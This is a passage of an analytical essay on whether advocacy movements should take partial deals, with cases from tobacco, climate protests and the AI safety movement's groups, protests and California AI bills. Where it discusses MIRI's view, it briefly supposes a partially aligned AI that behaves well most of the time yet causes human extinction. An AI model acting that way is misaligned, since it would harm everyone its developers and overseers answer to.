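The oil industry did better. The 2025 law ordered many more lease sales and reversed the act's royalty increase, and Congress had already approved the Mountain Valley pipeline in 2023. Purists can fairly say that the movement's concessions outlasted its gains. But a Republican majority that wanted more drilling would have ordered it whatever Democrats had agreed to in 2022, so the concessions probably made little difference, and the factories and power plants that companies built in the meantime are still there.

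### Road blocks in Britain and Germany

The best-known European groups reversed the pattern of the Green New Deal by pressing modest demands with disruptive tactics. Insulate Britain began blocking roads in September 2021. The public disliked the group, according to YouGov polling, but its protests got people talking about home insulation. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled when the campaign started.

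More coverage did not win Insulate Britain the program it wanted, and in February 2022 the group said it had failed. That November the government announced £1 billion for insulation, far less than the group's demands would have cost. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised heating bills, which is enough to explain the funding. The legislation that followed most directly from the blockades targeted the protesters. In 2022 Parliament introduced prison sentences for deliberately obstructing a road, which had previously carried only a fine.

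Just Stop Oil can point to Labour's pledge on new oil and gas licences, but the group's influence on that pledge is doubtful. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, condemned the group's tactics. The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, tried to link the two in voters' minds by claiming that the group's activists were writing Labour's energy policy, but Labour still won the 2024 election easily. The M25 survey found no damage to a moderate environmental group either, but activists who organized that blockade were sentenced to four and five years in prison in July 2024. The group held its last protest in April 2025. That November, the government kept its ban on licences to explore new fields but said it would allow some drilling linked to existing ones, so the demand that Just Stop Oil had declared won is now mostly, but not fully, met.

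In Germany, members of the Last Generation began gluing themselves to roads in early 2022. They asked for a speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour on motorways and a permanent €9 monthly ticket for public transport, and later for a citizens' assembly on ending the use of fossil fuels. They were also willing to make deals. In February 2023 they stopped blocking roads in Hanover after its mayor wrote to the parties in the national parliament in support of their demands.

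German newspapers seldom presented the Last Generation as having moderate demands. *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (Meyer, Farjam, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage of the group with coverage of Fridays for Future in 6,632 articles from 21 news outlets across the political spectrum. Reports on Fridays for Future usually mentioned its demands and political goals. Reports on the Last Generation focused on extremism and criminality in every kind of outlet, so the argument was about whether the protests were legitimate. Right-leaning and tabloid outlets did this most, according to Climate Matters, the blog of the Hamburg team that did the research.

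Last Generation's tactics explain only part of this hostility. Conservative and right-wing outlets used angry language even about Fridays for Future, and populist ones tended to treat any climate protest as criminal. These outlets would have criticized Last Generation even if its tactics had been milder. The tactics seem to have mattered more in the serious newspapers, which discussed climate justice when they covered Fridays for Future. These are the outlets a movement most needs if it wants politicians to consider its proposals.

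In May 2023 police raided the homes of Last Generation members while investigating the group as a suspected criminal organization. Its members gave up gluing themselves to roads in January 2024, before parliament had granted any of the group's main demands. Its leaders later relaunched it as the New Generation, with less disruptive plans.

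## When is a partial deal worth taking?

The tobacco, nuclear and climate campaigners all had to guess whether refusing an offer would bring a better one. A short calculation shows how likely a better offer must be to justify refusing. Suppose a deal would deliver part of what a movement wants, starting now, while holding out would deliver either all of it later or nothing.

Let a be the share of the full benefit that the deal delivers, and H the number of years that matter. The deal is then worth aH, measured in years of full benefit, so 30% of the benefit for 30 years is worth as much as the whole benefit for nine. Holding out wins the whole benefit after T years with probability q. A win leaves H − T years in which to enjoy it, so holding out is worth q(H − T) on average. If the deal shuts out anything stronger, the movement should hold out only when

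q(H − T) > aH

Suppose H = 30 and T = 11, the number of years between the collapse of the 1998 tobacco bill and the 2009 act. A win after 11 years leaves 19 years of benefit. A deal with a = 0.3 is worth nine years, so refusing it is better only if q exceeds 9/19, or 47%. A deal with a = 0.6 is worth 18 years, which raises the threshold to 95%. The threshold is always higher than a itself because the movement gets nothing while it waits.

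Many deals leave some chance of winning more later. Suppose that after signing, the movement still has a 20% chance of reaching the full benefit after the same 11 years. Success would add the missing 70% of the benefit for 19 years, so this chance adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 19 = 2.66 years to the deal's value. That raises the deal's value from nine years to 11.66, and the threshold for holding out rises to 61%.

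| Share the deal delivers (a) | Needed q if the deal shuts out anything stronger | Needed q if it leaves a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 95% | Never worth holding out |

If signing does not change the chance of full victory, refusing is never the better choice, because the movement gets the partial benefit while it waits. The case for refusal therefore depends on how much a deal would reduce the chance of full victory later. With a = 0.3, even a purist who sees a 70% chance of full victory without the deal should sign it, unless signing would cut that chance below 32%.

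A partial deal is worth taking if it is better than what would follow from refusing it, which is a stricter test than either camp tends to use. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* defines a classic compromise as one in which all sides sacrifice something to improve on the status quo. But a deal can improve on the status quo and still be worse than refusing, if it blocks something much better. Purists often make the opposite mistake and reject a deal because it has flaws. An essay in Lawfare argues that critics of state AI bills find real flaws, but that these don't support the critics' conclusion. A flawed bill may still be better than what would follow its defeat.

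The results depend heavily on how many years count. If only 15 do, winning after an 11-year wait leaves four years of full benefit, while the 30% deal is worth 4.5, so holding out is never the better choice. If 100 years count, the threshold falls to 34%. The rule assumes that a movement that holds out and fails gets nothing. If the movement could still get the same partial deal in year 11, the threshold would drop from 47% to 25%. The rule also favors waiting in two ways, by counting a benefit in year 25 as equal to one today and by ignoring any wish to avoid ending up with nothing.

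### What decides real cases

A deal can block later laws even if no clause forbids them. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model a politician who proposes a reform knowing that it will stay in force until somebody replaces it, and that an election will be held before anyone can. A modest reform makes a future sympathetic legislature less unhappy with the status quo, so that legislature will accept less further change. The reformer should therefore hold back if a friendly leader and a friendly legislature are likely to hold power together soon. If gridlock is likely, the reformer should take what is available, because it will probably last.

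One of their examples is the British House of Lords. In 1969 left-wing Labour politicians led by Michael Foot wanted to abolish the chamber, but they helped defeat a plan to weaken it because they feared that reform would make it more legitimate. The Lords still exists. Opponents of change can use the same logic by granting a partial reform to delay further reform. A Conservative government extended the vote to many working-class men in 1867, and by one account this postponed further reform for nearly 20 years.

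Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with an issue after passing a weak law. Dickens (2026) calls this regulation fatigue in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* and weighs it against the hope that weak rules make politicians more comfortable with strong ones. Dickens found inconclusive evidence on which effect is larger, so advocates have to judge each case separately.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the deal. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* examined 25 state laws that stopped towns from passing their own smoke-free rules. States had fully repealed ten of them, after an average of 11 years, which understates the usual wait because it leaves out the other 15. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Colorado kept its preemptive language on tobacco from the early 1970s until 2019. Many of these laws were not compromises. JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences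 of Preemption on Population Health* reports that of 12 states that preempted local smoke-free rules, only four passed a statewide law at the same time, so a was close to zero in the other eight.

A time limit on preemption can change whether a partial deal is worth taking. Suppose a preemption clause delays full victory without making it less likely. With a = 0.3, even a movement that was certain to win in 11 years should accept the clause unless it would delay that win by nearly five years or more. A three-year clause, like the one in the bipartisan House draft on AI, would pass this test. The preemption in the FRONTIER Act, another federal AI bill, has no end date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that this would be "permanently tying the hands of states." But a time limit helps only if it holds. Congress let the 1965 ban on state cigarette advertising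 rules expire, then brought it back a year later.

If a movement's leverage is rising, q goes up and T comes down. Segerie, an AI safety researcher, asks why campaigners should support something as weak as the FRONTIER Act when momentum for regulation seems strong. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thinks similar trends mean that people who want faster AI development should settle soon, because resisting regulation may become harder. If both are right, the safety side should ask for more, but not necessarily refuse to deal. Waiting two years to improve a from 0.3 to 0.5 is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the better offer is above 64%, assuming the old offer disappears. Offers do disappear, as the tobacco companies' withdrawal in 1998 shows.

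When an industry offers a deal, that is some evidence that it fears something worse. If a company that has never negotiated suddenly wants to talk, advocates should raise their estimate of q.

Advocates should also ask who negotiated the deal, because negotiators may want an agreement more than the people they represent do. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that agents are sometimes rewarded for reaching any agreement, more than for getting good terms. Examples include a lobbyist whose standing depends on passing bills and a charity whose funders expect a win. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because negotiators can't plausibly refuse a concession on the grounds that it would anger their supporters if those supporters will never find out.

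The order in which the two sides benefit also matters. An industry can often collect its concession, such as immunity, on the day a law takes effect, while the public's benefit arrives over decades and depends on regulators, budgets and courts. If a deal with a = 0.3 delivers for ten years before a later government guts it, it is worth three years instead of nine. If the industry still keeps its concession, the threshold for holding out falls from 47% to 16%. Something like this happened to the Inflation Reduction Act, whose clean energy credits Congress largely repealed while the oil industry kept its leases.

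Schelling suggests overcoming mistrust by dividing a bargain into small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. Legislators could do the same by granting protection from lawsuits one year at a time to companies that met that year's safety requirements. An industry that intends to comply should lose little by accepting this, so a refusal would be evidence that the industry does not intend to comply.

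### Harm that partial measures do not reduce

Smoking is close to the ideal case for pragmatists because its harm is divisible, meaning that each smoker who quits benefits whether or not anyone else does. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, so a law that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 4,800 people a year. Local rules also help people quit, and ChangeLab Solutions (2016) cites research that state bans on such rules make quitting less likely. If advocates refuse a weak tobacco law, the number of people who die as a result can therefore be estimated for each year they wait.

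The case for refusing a partial deal is strongest when partial measures would not reduce the harm. Many advocates of an AI pause think this is true of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement against it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories could not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. If other methods failed, states could carry out limited cyber and military operations against facilities developing it.

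In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason for wanting so much. They argue that an AI's goals need not match human ones perfectly, but that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic. An AI could behave well 95% of the time and still cause human extinction. If they are right, a law that makes AI companies somewhat more careful may prevent almost none of the harm, and *a* is close to zero.

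It does not follow that a is exactly zero. Extinction either happens or does not, but its probability can fall a little at a time, as with nuclear war. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 19.6%. That removes only 2% of the danger, so a = 0.02, but it would save more than 30 million lives in expectation. Purists who dismiss such a law have to show that it does not lower the probability, and they cannot do that by pointing to the scale of the disaster. Dickens, who wants a global ban, thinks mandatory testing has a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem and that weak rules could help expose frightening behavior before it is too late.

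A low value of a still greatly strengthens the purist's case, because even a slight drop in the later chance of a full ban is then enough to justify refusing a deal. If a deal would leave a 20% chance of a full ban, a purist with a = 0.02 should refuse it if the chance without the deal is above 23%. With a = 0.3, that chance would have to be above 61%. So accepting a clause that blocks stronger laws might be reasonable in exchange for a good tobacco law, but it is probably not worth it for a weak AI law if the all-or-nothing view is correct.

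A ban cannot prevent a disaster that happens before it, so the value of waiting for a ban in year T depends on how much of the danger comes after T. If half of it comes before, the ban can prevent at most half of the harm. Dickens argues that advocates should work on strong rules partly because time may be short. That is a good reason not to spend years on weak rules, but short timelines also make it riskier to refuse a deal in the hope of winning a ban a decade later.

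The argument also gives purists no reason to oppose weak rules that don't block stronger ones. Dickens notes that publicly supporting SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two state AI bills, did not crowd out anything stronger, because no stronger bill was competing with them.

### What the formula misses

The formula treats each offer as if it were the last, but movements bargain repeatedly, and refusing one deal may improve the next. Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up the freedom to concede. For example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can no longer hope for more than $16,000, and should accept that if it is better than not selling.

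A movement can use its reputation in place of the bet. If its leaders have told supporters for years that they will never accept immunity, they would lose their positions by conceding it, and the industry knows this. Schelling adds that people believe commitments to a principle more readily than commitments to a number, so "no immunity" is easier to defend than a particular cap on damages. In repeated bargaining, standing firm on a small matter also makes later threats more believable. A purist could reasonably refuse a deal that passes the formula's test if refusing would bring better offers for years afterwards.

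Schelling also warns that commitment can go wrong when both sides commit to incompatible positions, or when one side commits to something the other cannot accept, such as a total ban.

Having a single reputation can also hurt a movement that bargains on several fronts. Earlier theory held that a reputation for never conceding helps when two parties bargain alone. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who negotiates with two opponents at once. Everyone sees every concession, so giving way to one opponent reveals a willingness to give way to the other. If one of the opponents starts with the strongest reputation for stubbornness, the central player never does better than in two separate negotiations and sometimes does worse. If the central player's reputation is at least as strong as each opponent's, linking the negotiations makes no difference.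 A movement facing both legislators and an industry famous for fighting every lawsuit might therefore gain less from a record of refusal than Schelling's example suggests.

The formula also adds up benefits without accounting for who bears the losses. Kirshner (2018) observes that politicians often forge compromises at the expense of others, and that citizens have only imperfect ways to hold them to account. The smokers who would have lost their class actions in 1997 had no part in the negotiations, and neither did the people who would live near new oil leases in 2022. A concession can wrong such people even if it is far from rotten in Margalit's sense. This is a real objection to trading away other people's rights, but refusing a deal can also harm people who had no say, such as children who take up smoking while a movement holds out.

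Purists are also right to distrust estimates of q. People who have spent a year negotiating a deal tend to think that nothing better is coming, because a low q justifies their work. But purists have a similar incentive to overestimate q, since saying that victory is unlikely makes it harder to raise money and recruit volunteers. The estimate matters most when the offer is middling. At a = 0.6, hardly any honest forecast justifies refusing, whereas at a = 0.3, an adviser who reports a q of 55% as 40% changes the answer.

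One safeguard is for a movement to write down its estimate of q, and the least it would accept, before it sees an offer. It should also get estimates from people who will neither negotiate the deal nor campaign against it. The minimum has to stay secret, because an industry that learns of it will have little reason to offer more.

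## Who are the purists and pragmatists in the AI debate?

Several organizations campaigning against advanced AI want to stop companies from building superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe, and they disagree mainly about how to press for this. Other people think this demand is premature or hopeless, and work with legislators or AI companies on smaller measures.

### Demands and tactics

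In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No company paused. In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Its methods are conventional, mainly open letters, lobbying and alliances.

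Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, a network of local groups, in 2023. It wants a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems," according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the separately run PauseAI US. She wants a worldwide pause with no set end date, lasting until it is safe to continue. Both organizations hold legal and usually small protests, and their volunteers write to politicians.

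Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in February 2025 police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter. Stop AI is also hostile to much of the AI safety community. In February 2025, a member climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.

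ControlAI also has a radical agenda, but it lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. Its best-known success is persuading members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Alfour (2026) explains the strategy in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He thinks most politicians and voters have never heard of superintelligence or its dangers, and that policy groups worry too much about looking respectable because they act as if persuasion were the hard part. The signatures are decent evidence that legislators will listen to an extreme claim when someone explains it politely, but signing a statement is not the same as voting for a law.

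MIRI has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, and its demands go as far as those of any of these groups. Its leaders long treated persuading the general public as a distraction. They have now published a popular book, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The pragmatists include policy groups that seek particular rules from legislators, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the youth organization Encode. They also include safety researchers at the AI companies, who have won a lot of computing power for work on controlling AI systems. Critics call this "safetywashing" when the company keeps building more powerful models at the same speed.

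| Group | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI | Blockades, disruption, arrests |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | Pause until it is safe to continue | Legal protest, contact with politicians |
| MIRI | Treaty against superintelligence | Books, draft treaty, speeches |
| ControlAI | No superintelligence | Lobbying, advertising |
| FLI | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Open letters, lobbying, alliances |
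| Policy groups | Particular safety rules | Lobbying, expert advice |
| Safety staff at AI companies | More safety research and caution | Research, internal persuasion |

The first five groups all make radical demands, but only Stop AI also uses radical tactics. It is harder to say which of them are purists, because the companies have so far mostly ignored the protesters and offered them few compromises to refuse.

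### Strikes, a threat and a blockade

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had delivered a letter asking the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that he was two weeks into the fast and that others were fasting elsewhere. One was Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, who sat outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi, who had been to a short PauseAI protest, told Transformer he thought companies would respond only to people who came back every day and were "actually being annoying."

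Trazzi's demand was much milder than his method, a hunger strike. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. The promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless its rivals agreed too. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Trazzi stopped after a week, and Reichstadter after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

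That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from someone connected to Stop AI. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who tried to stop him from buying weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US then declared that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded." But Transformer reports that PauseAI had organized a protest with the accused man the year before. Both statements may be true if the protest came before the split, but an OpenAI employee reading the news probably wouldn't work out the dates.

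Moderates have also had to distance themselves from their own staff. Earlier in 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, dismissed its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Podcast recordings had come to light in which Sherman said that burning down the labs was the right response to the AI race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

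On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, while many people outside the movement cheered the attack on social media. A group that anyone can join online has little control over who joins, and its opponents can use its members to discredit it.

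By fall 2026, protesters had a new main target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and improve their successors. Anthropic says on its website that this is not inevitable but could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for." On November 19, as the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

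Around noon dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested four of them at about 2:30 p.m. for blocking the doors. One was Reichstadter, and an officer said that all four would get a ticket and a court date. Police in New York arrested at least four more people the same day at a separate protest at the Nasdaq exchange. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that its organizer, Stop Funding Billionaires, worried mainly about workers' pension money flowing into an AI bubble.

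The San Francisco crowd was more mixed than the arrests suggest. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, wanted governments to "step in" and forbid companies from developing technology that the companies themselves call dangerous, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). A lobbyist could make the same demand for legislation.

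Two days later, about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally demanding a moratorium, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). This legal event was nearly ten times the size of the one with arrests, though it had the advantage of falling on a Saturday. In March, Trazzi had organized a rally called Stop the AI Race, where Elmore and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

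On November 23 Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside the same Anthropic building. He was still there on December 2, his tenth day. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, gives his main demand as "stop doing RSI," the initials of recursive self-improvement. He has in fact named eight conditions, and says that meeting any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them, and four depend on what companies or governments do:

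- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

The other four are a long collapse of civil infrastructure, a convincing new theory of how agents make decisions, a better use for his time, and a decline in his health past limits he has set.

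Callender's tactics are among the most extreme in the movement, but he would end his hunger strike if Anthropic agreed to a warning label, which is about what Congress gave anti-smoking advocates in 1965. Anthropic has already told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," so the label would mostly repeat that warning to customers. By the definition used for the tobacco and climate campaigns, he is something of a pragmatist. He intends to make the same demand of OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

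### Pressure from outside or persuasion from inside

There have been only four arrests and a handful of fasts in the AI safety movement, though its members think everyone may die. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) describes a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, pointed to a similar gap in her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, written before PauseAI, Stop AI or ControlAI existed. She complained that people who feared extinction had mostly dismissed slowing AI as impossible or extreme without examining the idea.

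Grace answered that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, often without a world government or even much coordination. Human cloning is one example. Another is the strep A vaccine, which American regulators barred from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing around 500,000 people a year. Her examples prove that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that governments think will decide economic and military power. Still, Grace was mainly asking people to consider the option, and the harm from too much caution about advocacy is easy to miss, because nobody sees what an untried campaign would have achieved.

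Elmore made the fuller case for public pressure in 2023, arguing that the AI safety community was using only half of the available methods. Its members took jobs at AI companies, advised officials and did technical research, but almost nobody applied pressure from outside. Yet the insiders' requests depend on that pressure. An evaluator has to ask nicely for access to a company's models, whereas a company facing an angry public might beg for an evaluation. She also thought insiders confused the public, since most people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it.

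Elmore's model was the animal advocacy movement she came from. The Humane League runs protests and negotiates welfare commitments with food companies, and if a company refuses, more radical activists may break into its farms at night to film the animals. Elmore believes that demanding a full pause helps moderates in the same way, by making licensing or mandatory testing look like a reasonable compromise. She accepted that AI might become a partisan issue, and her nightmare was that Donald Trump would endorse a pause and turn everyone else against it. But she expected AI to become political whether or not safety advocates took part.

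Her own organization uses only the milder half of this model. Part of the pressure in the animal movement comes from people willing to break the law, which PauseAI forbids. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* reaches the same conclusion as Stop AI, that when warnings from researchers and campaigners are ignored, people turn to direct action against those causing the harm.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that building a popular movement for AI safety is a mistake. Popular movements need a fixed demand, he says, and AI safety cannot supply one because the useful policies keep changing. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a particular amount of computing power, would now be asking for something unworkable. He also thinks a movement would struggle to tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners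 can count deaths and move on from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, such as a company deciding to use its best models only internally instead of releasing them.

Events since 2023 support part of this. FLI's GPT-4 limit is long obsolete, and the protesters of November 2026 were asking for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which hardly featured in the early letters. But the campaign changed its demand without falling apart, and the one serious split, between PauseAI and Stop AI, was over breaking the law. Elmore also replies, reasonably, that campaigners need to convey only the spirit of the law. The demand "Don't build it until you can show it's safe" still applies when computing thresholds become outdated, although somebody has to write those thresholds.

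Leicht's other main argument is that organizing would undermine support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and he attributes the result partly to conservative opposition that senators believed was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had paid to organize that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. He prefers narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as artists, workers or young people, and advises funders to avoid movement-building altogether.

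This assumes that unorganized concern reaches politicians, which it often doesn't. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, where most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, met a politician's staff and heard that no constituent had ever raised it. The industry is also organizing. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety relative to its urgency and potential. Gates used to run such a group, and her post is a fundraising appeal, but nobody disputes that the industry has more money.

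Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safety measures for AI companies to use, offers a different defense of moderation in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He argues that it keeps people honest. He spends his time trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI, so they notice when he bluffs, and he can see whether anyone acts on his specific requests. Radicals, he says, address politicians and voters who know little about AI and have short attention spans. These audiences reward confidence and simple slogans, and radicals find it harder to notice when a politician is only pretending to agree.

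Shlegeris accepts that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and thinks that taking a job at one carries substantial risks to a person's judgment. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects, and says his argument is not a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy. The argument also doesn't fit some activists. One PauseAI campaign was about specific testing commitments that DeepMind had broken, so its members had to know the details. A volunteer who took part still agreed that he found it hard to have real two-way conversations with people at the companies.

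The sharpest reply, which other commenters attribute to MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that moderates make a different mistake, which is to settle on estimates because they sound sensible and cause no awkwardness among colleagues. Yudkowsky thinks this happened around 2020, when researchers at Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, took 2050 as a middle estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, and a report there put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He misdescribed one of the report's assumptions and accepted a correction, but 2050 does now look far too late.

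Another commenter pointed out that moderate beliefs and moderate strategies are different things. Someone can think extinction is likely and still decide that talking to Anthropic's engineers is the best use of their time. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine most of Shlegeris's argument. Informed listeners catch factual errors, but they are less help against an error they all share, and the staff of an AI company have strong incentives to believe that their work should continue.

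Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, argues for using many tactics at once. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the group's report on AI, says the climate movement benefited from having some people change the public conversation while others pursued shareholder votes or local campaigns. She thinks this worked because everyone agreed on the goal of limiting warming, and she is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a similar goal. Her example of a flank that helped is Insulate Britain, though its part in the later insulation funding is doubtful.

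Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of British abolitionists, who combined popular campaigning with allies in Parliament. They took 20 years (1787 to 1807) to end the slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself, and few people in the AI debate think they have that long.

### Allies and diluted aims

In March 2026 FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI. They were joined by groups that rarely agree with one another. Conservative and religious signatories include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Those on the left include Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed.

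Such a list addresses Elmore's fear of polarization better than a slogan could, because a Republican senator can support AI limits without appearing to join the left. But signing a declaration is easier than sponsoring a bill, because sponsors eventually have to rank their goals.

Other alliances have been more one-sided. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners in a "Freeze AI Now" walkout on October 20, 2026. They include Evitable and Stop the AI Race, which campaign mainly on the risks of advanced AI, but nearly all the others are progressive groups, such as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, partly to oppose new data centers.

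Leicht expects allies like these to take over. He argues that people join because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs, and that leaders gradually adopt those grievances because they are easier to campaign on than the behavior of a superintelligence. Some evidence supports his premise. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints, though he says the group always brings politicians back to extinction.

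Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the result. If extinction is everyone's lowest priority, people who care about it need partners to get it into a bill at all. Sherman, who now runs his own campaign groups, calls jobs, children and data centers "side roads" to the same destination.

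McCoy is probably right that campaigning on extinction risk alone will not achieve much, but a law won by a coalition may not address that risk. A law can give unions job protections and parents rules on chatbots for children while doing nothing about superintelligence, and companies would much rather accept those rules than stop training new models. PauseAI US tries to prevent this by welcoming anyone worried about AI, for any reason, as long as they support a pause. Elmore argues that a pause would at least keep all of these harms from getting worse, so these groups have a reason to want it too. But they will want it only until someone offers a law aimed at their own complaint, which would be much easier to pass.

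## What have compromises over AI law looked like?

The drafts and amendments from bargaining over AI law show what each side gave up and roughly what it got in return. The record starts in California, home to most of the leading American AI companies.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

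OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic urged Wiener in July 2024 to remove provisions that it thought lay outside the bill's "safety core," including broad powers to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener limited those powers, dropped a planned state agency and softened the standard of care. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's suggestions, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," although Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 despite the concessions, objecting that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them.

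Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, partly on their report. It became law exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Legislators removed mandatory audits shortly before the final vote.

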